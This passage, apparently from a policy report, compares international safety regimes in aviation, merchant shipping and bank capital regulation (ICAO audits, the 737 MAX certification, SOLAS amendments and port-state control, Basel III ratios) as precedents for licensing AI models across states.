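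The United States began doing so in 1992, seven years before the universal audits, after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island in 1990. Under its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It measures them against ICAO's standards rather than American rules, which makes the programme easier for other governments to accept. Countries that pass are in Category 1, and those that fail are in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing American routes, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot put their own flight numbers on those airlines' flights.

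Thailand has faced both ICAO's audits and restrictions imposed by individual states. ICAO audited the Thai regulator in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how it certified airlines. Within weeks Japan and South Korea were blocking new flights by Thai carriers, and in June ICAO published a significant safety concern. That autumn Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority, which began recertifying the country's airlines. The FAA nevertheless moved Thailand to Category 2 in December. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand to Category 1 until April 2025.

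The downgrade had little effect on Thailand at first, because no Thai airline was then flying to the United States, but it kept Thai airlines from returning. The FAA's sanction has no effect on a country whose airlines don't want to fly to the United States, and the European Union's is limited in the same way. The FAA also took seven and a half years longer than ICAO to be satisfied, which shows that passing an ICAO review doesn't oblige anyone else to lift their restrictions.

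The EU's list of banned airlines dates from 2006. Two years earlier, a plane operated by the Egyptian charter company Flash Airlines had crashed in the Red Sea, killing 148 people, most of them French. Switzerland had already banned the airline from its airspace, but few people outside the Swiss authorities knew. EU law now requires a single public list for all member states. The Commission, advised by national experts, can ban a single airline, or every airline a country has certified if it concludes that the country's regulator cannot or will not do its job. It put all of Indonesia's airlines on the list in 2007, allowed Garuda and a few others back in 2009, and cleared the last of them in 2018.

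A blanket ban punishes good airlines for the failings of their regulator, which is unfair but gives them a strong motive to lobby their own government. The American method leaves existing flights alone and limits growth, a milder penalty that a government can ignore for longer. Both methods work only because ICAO's standards and findings already exist. Without them, authorities in each large market would be acting on their own opinion of other countries' regulators, and a penalised government could plausibly call it protectionism.

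### Regional bodies for states without inspectors

Many regulators fail because they have too few qualified staff. ICAO reports that 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because airlines pay better. In a country with two airlines and one large airport, a full set of specialist inspectors would also have too little to do.

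Groups of neighbouring states have therefore set up regional safety oversight organisations, which employ inspectors jointly and lend them to members. The East African Community has one, as do the Pacific islands and a group of West African states. A member can delegate inspections, training or the review of applications to its regional body, but it remains responsible under the Convention and must keep enough staff of its own to act on the inspectors' reports.

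Nigeria's recent results are the most favourable example of the arrangement. An ICAO audit in 2023 gave it 70.12 per cent. Okeke-Korieocha, aviation correspondent of the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, writes that the regional body, BAGASOO, lent experts before and during ICAO's return visit. After that visit, in April 2026, Nigeria's score stood at 91.45 per cent, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. The 21-point rise should be discounted somewhat, because such visits check whether a state has corrected the problems found earlier and do not repeat the whole audit. It is also unclear how much BAGASOO contributed, since Nigeria had analysed the causes of its failures and drawn up its own plans to correct them.

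ICAO now offers to assess and score regional bodies, so that states can judge how far to trust the ones they delegate to. Assessment is voluntary, and the regional body pays for it. ICAO completed the first assessment under the current rules, of the East African body, in October 2024 and planned another by the end of 2026.

EU member states have gone furthest in pooling this work. They transferred the approval of aircraft designs to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which can afford engineers and test pilots that few of them could employ alone. When the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in 2019 after two crashes, EASA could therefore review the design itself instead of relying on the US regulator, a choice that most of the world's regulators did not have.

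### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. For decades the agency had let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf, and since 2009 Boeing itself had chosen and managed the employees who did so. The new aircraft had software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. During development Boeing more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail surface each time it activated, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change.

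Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Both aircraft had foreign registrations, so Indonesia and Ethiopia had issued their airworthiness certificates. Article 33 covers those certificates, which belong to individual aircraft. Regulators accept each other's design approvals mainly through bilateral agreements and habit, and much of the world routinely accepted the FAA's. Neither the articles nor the bilateral agreements were much use in catching the error. The test in Article 33 is whether a state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum, and American requirements were well above it. The FAA failed in applying them, having lost track of what the company was doing in its name.

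ICAO's auditors look for that weakness by examining whether regulators supervise the work they delegate. According to ICAO, "less than half" of states still lack an effective process for this. An AI regulator with a small technical staff would face the same temptation, since the developer knows the model best and has already run tests on it.

Other states grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States, which had certified it, reversing the usual order. China stopped its airlines from flying the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, EASA grounded it a day later, and dozens of other states closed their airspace to it. The FAA followed on 13 March, three days after the crash. Governments that acted early could rely on Article 9 of the Chicago Convention, which allows a state to prohibit flights temporarily for public safety if it treats aircraft of all nationalities alike. A duty to recognise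 other states' AI licences would need a similar exception, because the importing state may see the danger before the licensing state acknowledges it.

Experts from nine other aviation authorities then joined the FAA and NASA to review the certification. They reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked, and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf. The FAA cleared a modified MAX in November 2020. EASA examined the flight controls itself, including parts that Boeing had not changed, and had its own pilots fly the aircraft before approving it in January 2021. Canada approved the aircraft the same month with a cockpit procedure that the FAA had not required. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023.

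Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020, and EASA has since insisted on examining Boeing's new designs more closely before accepting American findings. Most countries lack the test pilots and software engineers to do the same. They still have to choose whose approval to accept, though for the MAX they could at least compare the American review with European and Canadian ones.

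## Merchant shipping: treaty rules applied by flag states and private inspectors

A Greek shipping company can register a tanker in Liberia, pay a Norwegian firm to inspect it and use it to carry Brazilian oil to Rotterdam. Liberia certifies the tanker as safe, under conventions drawn up at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency in London. An airline normally gets its licence from the state where it does business, but shipowners can choose which state certifies their ships. Shipping therefore has a long record of what happens to minimum standards when states compete to issue licences.

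### Flag states, classification societies and ports

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the state whose flag a ship flies must exercise effective control over its construction, equipment and crew. IMO's conventions turn that general duty into detailed requirements for hulls, lifeboats and fire doors, and the flag state issues certificates confirming that the ship meets them.

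Flag states usually leave most of the inspecting to classification societies, which began in eighteenth-century London as a service to insurers who wanted to know which ships were sound. The largest societies now employ surveyors in ports all over the world. A shipowner pays a society to check the ship against the society's own technical rules, and the flag state usually authorises the same society to carry out the surveys required by treaty. The Marshall Islands, which has about 40,000 people and one of the world's largest merchant fleets, would find it very hard to do these surveys itself. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) allows this delegation but requires the flag state to guarantee that the surveys are complete and efficient.

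When the ship reaches a foreign port, local inspectors may board it. They must accept valid certificates unless they have clear grounds to believe the ship does not match them. In that case, they can inspect it further and hold it until the owner corrects the faults. The Paris MoU (2026), a European and Canadian agreement that coordinates these checks, describes them as a way to enforce the rules when the owner and the flag state have failed.

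In the three-state case, B is like the flag state and C is like the port state. But C has less leverage than Rotterdam, because a ship has to come into port to unload, while a model can serve C's users from a data centre that C's inspectors never enter.

### Amendments that bind unless states object

IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* states that the convention's main objective is to specify minimum standards for ships, so the convention corresponds to the grade 3 clause. Governments adopted the first version of SOLAS in 1914, in response to the sinking of the Titanic. The current version dates from 1974 and took effect in 1980.

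The 1960 version of the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS) could change only when two thirds of the parties formally accepted an amendment. Governments were rarely opposed, but accepting an amendment meant taking it through a ministry or parliament, and every new party raised the number of acceptances needed. None of the amendments that IMO adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances. The 1974 version therefore introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical chapters, so that an amendment takes effect unless enough parties object.

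IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, enlarged to include every party to SOLAS, adopts an amendment by two thirds of the parties present and voting. IMO sends it to all parties, who have two years to object unless the committee sets another period of at least a year. According to the treaty text in i-law, a maritime law database, the amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected. With about 170 parties, nearly 60 would have to object to defeat an amendment by number alone. Jahajee's *How does a convention comes into force*, which repeats IMO's own explanation, gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time to entry into force.

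One recent result is a requirement for new container ships and bulk carriers of 3,000 gross tonnage or more to carry an electronic inclinometer, which records how far the ship rolls. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*. A new convention takes far longer, because tacit acceptance helps only once states have joined the treaty that contains it. States agreed a protocol on compensation for accidents with hazardous cargo in 2010, and it met the first condition for entry into force only in April 2026, when four European states ratified together.

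The tonnage test protects those who bear most of the cost, but it also concentrates power. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register well over 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, so with one or two other large registers they could block any amendment. An AI treaty that weighted objections by computing power would probably let the United States block amendments alone. If the treaty instead counted every state's objection equally, dozens of states without a frontier developer could bind the few that have one, and those few might not join.

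### Rules that IMO did not write

For most of its history, SOLAS contained little about how strong a ship's hull must be. IMO left that to classification societies, which had been writing hull rules for more than a century. Since 1998 a SOLAS regulation has required ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a classification society that the flag state recognises, or national standards that give an equivalent level of safety. The regulation gives legal force to another body's standards by citing them, which is called incorporation by reference. It does not specify an edition, so when a society revises its hull rules, the treaty's requirements for the ships it classes also change, without a vote at IMO.

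UNCLOS uses a looser formula, requiring flag states to conform to "generally accepted" international regulations without naming them. Flag states' pollution laws must have at least the same effect as such rules. The phrase also sets an upper limit for coastal states, which may regulate the design or equipment of foreign ships passing through their territorial sea only to give effect to generally accepted rules. This wording has let a treaty signed in 1982 keep up with forty years of IMO amendments. But no body decides when a rule has become generally accepted, and lawyers disagree about whether wide ratification is enough or whether states must also apply the rule in practice.

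### The Erika and the Prestige

Two accidents exposed how much the system relied on classification societies whose customers were the shipowners. On 12 December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old tanker under the Maltese flag, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. The Italian society RINA had classed it only since 1998. Weeks before the sinking, a RINA surveyor had noted corrosion and asked for a closer examination by January, and the ship kept trading.

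In November 2002 the Prestige, a tanker of similar age, suffered hull damage in a storm off north-western Spain. Spain refused it shelter and ordered it out to sea, where it broke up and released more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. The ship flew the Bahamian flag, and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had passed it in a major survey the year before.

Courts reached different conclusions about whether the inspection firms should pay. A French court convicted RINA of pollution, along with the oil company Total and others, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012, leaving them jointly liable for some €200 million. That year a US appeals court rejected Spain's claim against ABS because Spain had not shown that ABS was reckless. A coastal state harmed by a firm's negligent survey therefore could not count on compensation from that firm.

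Flag states kept using private surveyors after both accidents, because the societies had engineers and a worldwide network that most flag states lacked. But governments began to supervise the societies. The European Union already had a list of societies that member states could authorise. After the Erika it set rules on what a negligent society must pay back to the state that had relied on it, and created a maritime safety agency whose staff inspect the societies' offices. Since 2009 the European Commission has been able to fine a society up to five per cent of its turnover or withdraw its recognition. IMO followed with a mandatory code for recognised organisations, in force since 2015.

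IMO also revisited the hull rules it had left to industry. In late 2002 the Bahamas, the Prestige's flag state, and Greece, where its managers were based, proposed that IMO set goals for ship construction and check the societies' rules against them. The resulting standards apply to large oil tankers and bulk carriers contracted from July 2016. They require, for example, that a hull last 25 years in North Atlantic conditions. The societies still write the rules, but IMO's auditors examine them, and in 2016 IMO confirmed that the rules of twelve societies met its goals. That confirmation came more than thirteen years after the proposal, even though ship structure is a far more settled science than AI evaluation.

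This supervision has had to extend to the specialist firms that measure how much corrosion has thinned a ship's steel plates. Surveyors rely on these firms' readings, and under amendments in force since 1 January 2026, the flag state's administration also audits the firms. An AI treaty that required an independent evaluator would face the question of whether to supervise the evaluator's subcontractors too.

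Port inspectors now also publish grades for the classification societies. The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) rates each society by how often inspectors detained a ship for a fault the society should have caught. From 2023 to 2025, ABS had 5 such detentions in 6,270 inspections and RINA had 25 in 6,878, and both have the top rating. A residual group of small societies is at the bottom, with 35 in 342. These figures cannot show whether the large societies are better because of the reforms or because owners of worn-out ships take them elsewhere.

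### Open registries

An open registry accepts ships whose owners have no other connection with the country. Panama began to attract foreign owners in the 1920s and Liberia in the late 1940s, with low taxes, few restrictions on hiring foreign crews and little paperwork. The registries earn fees from each ship, so a strict registry risks losing ships and their fees.

Private companies run some of these registries. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, a private company runs the Marshall Islands' register from Virginia and used to run Liberia's, though sources in the United States and the Marshall Islands may describe the islands' register as national. Another Virginia company, LISCR, now runs Liberia's. A government can therefore delegate both the register and the surveys while remaining responsible for them under the treaty.

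UNCLOS requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define it. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states cannot treat a registration as invalid merely because the link is weak. A 1986 UN convention that would have required some national ownership or crewing never entered into force, partly because the large open registries had no reason to join. States that wanted better ships turned to their own ports, where their authority was undisputed.

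### Port inspection and the grading of flags

Fourteen European countries signed the Paris MoU in 1982, and it now has 27 active members, with Russia suspended since 2022. Its inspectors check foreign ships against the IMO conventions and labour rules. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times (4.18 per cent of inspections) and banned 19 ships from the region's ports. The equivalent Asia-Pacific agreement carried out 35,546 inspections that year, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*.

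Each year the Paris MoU sorts flags into white, grey and black lists, using three years of results. Its yardstick is a detention rate of 7 per cent. For a flag with N inspections, it expects 0.07N detentions and allows a margin for chance:

*margin = 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)*

A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed the expected number plus the margin, and on the white list if they fall below the expected number minus the margin. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, compared with about 10 expected and a black-list limit of 15. The table gives results for several flags, with detention rates calculated from the Paris MoU's counts.

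| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate (%) | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3 | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9 | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2 | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8 | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9 | Black |

The three large open registries are all on the white list, so an open registry is not necessarily a bad one. They could lose many ships if their standards slipped, because shipowners avoid flags that attract inspectors. But the white list is not very demanding. Panama qualifies with a detention rate above the regional average, because the list's limit is well above that average too. Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* reports 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black.

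The grades affect how often inspectors board a ship. Ships from good flags with good records may go two years or more between routine inspections, while high-risk ships can expect one about every six months. Port states thus reward a careful flag state by inspecting its customers' ships less often, without having to accuse any government of breaking a treaty.

Whether ships are getting safer is less clear. The detention rate has risen for two years and is well above its 2019 level of 2.99 per cent, but it was 3.9 per cent in 2016 and 2017. Inspectors also choose ships by risk, so a higher rate can result from better targeting. According to the Asia-Pacific agreement, casualties and detentions in its region have fallen together. Effective inspection could explain this, but so could newer ships.

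Grading of this kind would not carry over to AI regulators, since a state that licenses three developers produces no meaningful failure rate.

### Ships and seafarers from outside the system

An owner could try to escape the rules by registering in a state that had never joined SOLAS, but a protocol to the convention requires parties to apply its rules to ships of non-parties as far as necessary to give them "no more favourable treatment". IMO's conventions on pollution and on seafarers' training contain similar clauses. Port states can do this because ships have no general right to enter foreign ports. The rule removes most of the commercial advantage of staying outside the treaty, which is one reason SOLAS covers almost the entire world fleet. An importing state could treat AI models the same way if it could check what had happened before their release.

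Governments fixed the training convention in a different way. Like the clause that asks only for "adequate testing", its 1978 version often required seafarers to be trained to the satisfaction of the flag state or the state issuing the certificate, so standards varied. In 1995 governments rewrote it with specific competences and required each party to send IMO evidence of its courses, examinations and certificates. Independent experts reviewed the evidence, and in December 2000 IMO published its first list of parties that had shown they gave the convention full effect, with 71 countries and one associate member. A flag state uses the list when it decides whose officers to accept on its ships.

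Most applicants soon qualified, and the review relied mainly on documents. The European Union therefore kept sending its own inspectors to maritime colleges abroad. After years of critical findings, it threatened to stop recognising certificates from the Philippines, which supplies tens of thousands of officers to European ships. It withdrew the threat only in 2023. As with the FAA's separate review of Thailand, regulators in a large market were unwilling to rely on an international body's approval alone.

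### Audits of member states

IMO began voluntary audits of its member states in the mid-2000s and made them mandatory in 2016. Auditors assess states against the IMO Instruments Implementation Code, which covers their duties as flag, port and coastal states. They check whether each state has put the conventions into national law, trained its surveyors, supervised its classification societies and investigated accidents. The first mandatory cycle covered 168 member states, or 94 per cent of the membership, according to IIMS's *IMO concludes first mandatory audit cycle covering 168 Member States*.

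IMO publishes much less than ICAO does and has no public table of scores by country. A government can appoint an authorised person to read other states' summary reports and correction plans, but the public gets only the consolidated reports, which IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme* describes as anonymous. The first covered 18 audits from 2016, with 267 findings, or about 15 per state, and 748 root causes, according to IMO's *Analysis of the First Consolidated Audit Summary Report*.

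IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)* identified five main areas of recurrent findings and four of root causes in that first report. A separate analysis covers four consolidated reports, drawn from 68 audits between 2016 and 2019. Common failings include slow transfer of amendments into national law, missing reports to IMO and weak supervision of the societies that act for the state. The slow transfer is a direct result of tacit acceptance, since the treaty can change faster than a small ministry can legislate. States often trace the failings to a shortage of qualified staff or poor coordination between ministries.

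Secrecy probably made it easier for states to accept compulsory audits, but it leaves insurers, cargo owners and journalists unable to tell a good regulator from a bad one. Under the Paris MoU, a ship can have low-risk status only if its flag state is on the white list and has submitted evidence of an IMO audit. The evidence has to show that the audit took place, but not how well the flag state did.

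### False flags

In 2017 the Democratic Republic of the Congo told IMO that about 73 ships were fraudulently using its flag (IMO, *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*). By early 2026 IMO had counted 529 ships flying false flags, 356 of which belonged to no classification society (Company of Master Mariners of Australia, *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*). The count stood at 587 in November, and nearly 40 states had reported misuse of their flags (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*).

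Fraudsters set up websites that imitate maritime authorities and sell fake certificates. Landlocked Malawi found a fake Malawian register, and ships have claimed the flag of Tonga, which closed its international register in 2002. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, because more governments now check and notify IMO.

Russia's "shadow fleet", the ageing tankers that carry its oil in defiance of Western sanctions, accounts for only some of these ships. Against the wider trend, false flags in that fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026, according to research by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank, reported in The Maritime Executive's *CREA* (2026). European forces had begun to board such ships, which UNCLOS allows a warship to do on the high seas if it reasonably suspects that a vessel has no nationality. Under Western pressure,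 Barbados and Palau had removed all sanctioned shadow tankers from their registers and Panama had cut its number by almost two thirds, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags* (2026).

Many of the tankers then moved to a real flag. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 ships joined the Russian register, 87 per cent of them already under sanctions. One was the Phoenix, formerly the Boracay, which French commandos boarded in 2025. It had flown the flags of Liberia, Mongolia, Gabon, Djibouti and others, including Benin, where it was never registered (The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026)). Now that it has genuine Russian papers, European navies can no longer use statelessness as a legal ground for boarding it.

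Another ship that joined the Russian register, the gas carrier Arctic Metagaz, suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean in March 2026. Russia mounted no salvage operation, leaving Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship. Port inspection offers little protection against such cases, because a tanker can pass a country's coast without calling at its ports. The Paris MoU acknowledges that these ships fall outside its regular inspections.

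IMO's Legal Committee approved guidelines on ship registration in April 2026. Under the guidelines, registers should verify a ship's identity, true owners and insurance, confirm that its previous register has deleted it, and supervise private companies that run registers. The guidelines are voluntary, and delegates did not fully agree on whether registers should check national sanctions lists, according to LISCR's *LEG 113 Meeting Summary*. Liberia, which had proposed its own draft, argued that the problem was non-compliant flags, whether open or national. That position favours Liberia because it has an open register. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026), no binding international rules on registering ships exist. Each flag state still decides for itself which ships to admit, even after more than a century of common safety rules.

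## Bank capital: a numerical minimum without a treaty

Banking's common rules, unlike shipping's, do not rest on treaties. Since 1988 the main financial powers have nevertheless all required their banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Capital is money from shareholders and some long-term investors, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Risk weights scale each loan by how risky it is, so a loan of 100 with a weight of 50 per cent counts as 50 and requires 4 of capital.

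Outsiders can check this figure against a bank's published accounts, so it is far more exact than a phrase like "adequate testing". An AI treaty that set a passing score on a safety test would also depend on a number, and the long history of bank capital rules provides evidence of how numerical minimums work in practice.

### A committee with no legal powers

The number comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. The central bank governors of a group of rich countries founded it at the end of 1974, a few months after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left foreign banks unpaid in the middle of currency trades. The committee first worked on who should supervise a bank's foreign branches. According to *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021), it hoped to bring national laws closer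 together indirectly, through guidelines its members agreed by consensus.

The committee admits members by invitation. Its members came from 13 countries until 2009, when it admitted China, India, Brazil and others. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or supervisory authorities, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial regulator KNF. In its charter, the Basel Committee (2018) states that it has no formal supranational authority and that its decisions "do not have legal force". *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* explains that the charter is not a treaty and that the committee has no legal personality.

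Members nevertheless promise each other to put each standard into domestic law by an agreed date and to let the other members review the result. The standards are minimums, as in a grade 3 clause, so a member may demand more. A member that cannot copy a standard word for word should seek "the greatest possible equivalence". The committee decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision, whereas ICAO's Council needs only a two-thirds vote.

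A Basel standard binds a bank only after a national authority has turned it into law. In the United States three federal agencies do this by issuing rules, in the EU the Parliament and the member states pass a regulation, and in Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is responsible. A bank with too little capital then breaks its own country's law. If a country never adopts the standard, it has broken a promise, but no other state can take it to court.

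### The accord of 1988

The committee's work on capital grew out of the Latin American debt crisis. Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not pay its foreign debts, and several of the largest American banks had lent the region more than their capital. When the Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 along with the funding. The Act required US regulators to set capital minimums and to encourage other governments to strengthen their own banks. American banks did not want to bear the cost alone, because Japanese banks held much less capital relative to their assets and were taking business from them.

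Talks in Basel went slowly, mainly because members disagreed about what counted as capital. In January 1987 the US agencies and the Bank of England stopped waiting for the committee and published a joint proposal with one definition of capital and one scale of risk weights, which they wanted other countries to join. Every large international bank needed a presence in New York and London, and regulators in both cities could consider a foreign bank's capital when it applied to open or buy a business there. It is hard to establish how explicitly they threatened to use this power, but other governments could see that these regulators might soon judge foreign banks by terms that only the US and Britain had written.

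Japan reached an understanding with the pair by September. European governments, which were drafting their own rules, preferred to settle the matter in Basel. The committee published a draft in December 1987, the governors endorsed the final accord in July 1988, and members had until the end of 1992 to apply it. Years of discussion had been inconclusive, but agreement came eighteen months after the bilateral deal. In the three-state case, the equivalent would be for A and C to agree on licence terms and make it harder for models licensed on weaker terms to enter either market.

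To secure agreement, the committee compromised on the definition of capital. Japanese banks held large blocks of shares that they had bought cheaply decades earlier, and the accord let them count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains towards the lower-quality half of their capital. Tokyo share prices collapsed after 1989, which wiped out much of this capital. In 1998 the Japanese government let banks value their shares at what they had paid. This kept losses out of the ratio, so the 8 per cent minimum still applied but was a weaker requirement.

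### The ratios of Basel III

The accord's original weights were crude. Every company carried 100 per cent, so a loan to a secure multinational required as much capital as one to a struggling start-up. In 2004 the committee published a revision, Basel II, that let large banks calculate weights with their own statistical models if their supervisors approved. Then came the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, in which governments had to rescue banks that had recently reported healthy ratios. The committee responded with Basel III, first published in December 2010. Its main requirements are:

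| Requirement | Level | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity (shareholders' money, the most reliable kind) | 4.5% | Risk-weighted assets |
| Tier 1 capital (common equity and similar instruments) | 6% | Risk-weighted assets |
| Total capital | 8% | Risk-weighted assets |
| Conservation buffer, in common equity | 2.5% on top | Risk-weighted assets |
| Countercyclical buffer, set by each country | 0 to 2.5% on top | Risk-weighted assets |
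| Surcharge for the most important global banks | 1 to 3.5% on top | Risk-weighted assets |
| Leverage ratio, in tier 1 capital | 3% | All exposures, without risk weights |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 100% | Cash outflows in a 30-day crisis |
| Net stable funding ratio | 100% | Stable funding needed over one year |

The minimum for total capital is still 8 per cent, as it was in 1988, but Basel III requires more of it to be common equity. Under the older rules a bank could meet the minimum with common equity of only 2 per cent. It now needs 4.5 per cent, or 7 per cent with the conservation buffer. A bank whose capital falls into the buffer can stay open but must restrict dividends and bonuses, so its supervisor has a penalty short of closure.

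### How two banks can meet the same ratio with different capital

Risk weights matter as much as the ratio. Suppose a bank has lent 100 billion to home buyers and the standard weight for such loans is 35 per cent. (The weights here are illustrative.)

*Standard weight: 100 billion × 35% × 8% = 2.8 billion of capital*

A second bank has an identical loan book, but its regulator lets it set the risk weight with its own model. The model uses data from years when defaults were low and produces a weight of 10 per cent.

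*Bank's model: 100 billion × 10% × 8% = 0.8 billion of capital*

Both banks meet the 8 per cent minimum exactly. But a 1 per cent loss on the loans would wipe out the second bank's capital and leave the first with 1.8 billion. Basel II allows both methods, so neither regulator has broken the accord.

Swedish banks' models gave home loans risk weights of around 5 per cent. In 2013 Sweden's regulator imposed a minimum of 15 per cent, which it raised to 25 per cent the following year. A strict state could correct low weights at its own banks, but it could not make other countries do the same.

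In December 2017 the committee agreed on a general limit, the output floor, as part of its final revision of Basel III. A bank that uses models must count risk-weighted assets equal to at least 72.5 per cent of the total that the standard weights would give.

*With the floor: 100 billion × 35% × 72.5% × 8% = 2.03 billion of capital*

The floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, not to each kind of loan. Suppose the second bank also has 100 billion of company loans, with a standard weight of 100 per cent and a modelled weight of 90 per cent. Its models give total risk-weighted assets of 100 billion (10 from the home loans and 90 from the company loans). Under the standard weights the total is 135 billion, so the floor is 72.5 per cent of that, or about 98 billion. This is below the modelled total, so the floor has no effect and the home loans keep their 10 per cent weight.

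The leverage ratio is a cruder safeguard because it ignores weights. A bank whose only assets were the 100 billion of home loans would need about 3 billion of tier 1 capital to meet it, whatever weights its model produced.

### Banks that rated the same loans

In 2013 the committee tested how much banks' risk models differ by asking 32 large international banks to assess the same hypothetical loans to governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on the order of borrowers from safest to riskiest, but disagreed about how likely each borrower was to default and how much they would lose if it did. For a bank with a true capital ratio of 10 per cent, these differences could move the reported ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though most of the banks were well inside that range.

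The committee also analysed data from more than 100 major banks to find out why average risk weights differed so much. It concluded that up to three quarters of the variation came from real differences in the riskiness of what the banks held. The rest, at least a quarter, came from the practices of banks and their supervisors.

Results for trading portfolios varied more. In an exercise published the same year, banks calculated the capital they would need for the same diversified hypothetical portfolio, and their answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Part of the gap arose because supervisors multiply the result of a bank's model by a factor they choose. In a second round, the banks' answers differed more when the positions were more complex.

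The banks disagreed about default risk partly because large companies and governments seldom default, so there was little data to check a risk model against. AI evaluators have even less evidence about catastrophic failures. An AI regulator could copy the exercise cheaply by asking several evaluators to test the same AI model before writing a passing score into a licence.

### Grades for national rules

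The committee began its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme in 2012. Officials from other member countries compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, clause by clause, and estimate how much each departure changes the ratios of that jurisdiction's banks. They grade the rules, overall and part by part, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Unlike IMO, the committee publishes each report with the country's name and grades.

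Several governments, including Brazil's and China's, amended their rules during their assessments and received better grades. This is the best evidence that peer review changed anything. But the assessors grade the rules, not how well supervisors enforce them. Their grades roughly correspond to the part of an aviation audit in which the weakest regions have nearly caught up with the strongest.

In December 2014 the assessors found the European Union, whose nine Basel members then included Britain, materially non-compliant overall, the worst such grade any member had received. They objected mainly that EU law reduced the capital banks needed for loans to small businesses, let banks that otherwise used models give European governments' bonds a risk weight of zero, and exempted derivatives with most non-financial companies from a capital charge for the risk that the customer's credit would deteriorate.

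The committee imposed no penalty because it has no power to do so. The Financial Action Task Force, which grades countries on money laundering, can at least publish a list that makes banks wary of doing business with the countries on it. In 2019 the EU extended the small-business discount to larger loans and added another for infrastructure. Its next banking reform, in 2024, kept both discounts as well as the exemption for derivatives.

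The United States received a better grade, "largely compliant", in the same month, although the assessors graded its rules on securitisation (the bundling of loans into tradable securities) "materially non-compliant". One cause was an American law passed after the crisis that forbids bank regulators to rely on private credit ratings, which the Basel text used. Some differences of this kind arise because a national legislature was addressing a different problem, not because it wanted to help domestic banks.

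### The final rules, nine years on

Members had until January 2022 to begin applying the 2017 revision, and in 2020 the committee gave them another year because of the pandemic. In May 2025 the central bankers and supervisors who oversee the committee repeated that they expected all members to adopt the rules in full and as soon as possible. By then Switzerland and Japan had done so, but the three largest financial centres had not finished. Canada had adopted the rules but then stopped raising its output floor, which stood at 67.5 per cent.

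| | Most of the final rules | Rules for trading risk |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since January 2025 | From January 2027, with increases in capital offset until the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | From January 2027 | From January 2027, except banks' own models, from January 2028 |
| United States | Not final in early December 2026 | Not final in early December 2026 |

US regulators first tried to go further than the accord. Their 2023 draft would have raised the largest banks' requirements by 19 per cent, and a softer plan the next year would have raised them by 9 per cent, according to Banking Dive. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the 2023 draft failed after Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors opposed it. A member's right to exceed the minimum is of little use if its banks can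 defeat the attempt by pointing to looser rules abroad.

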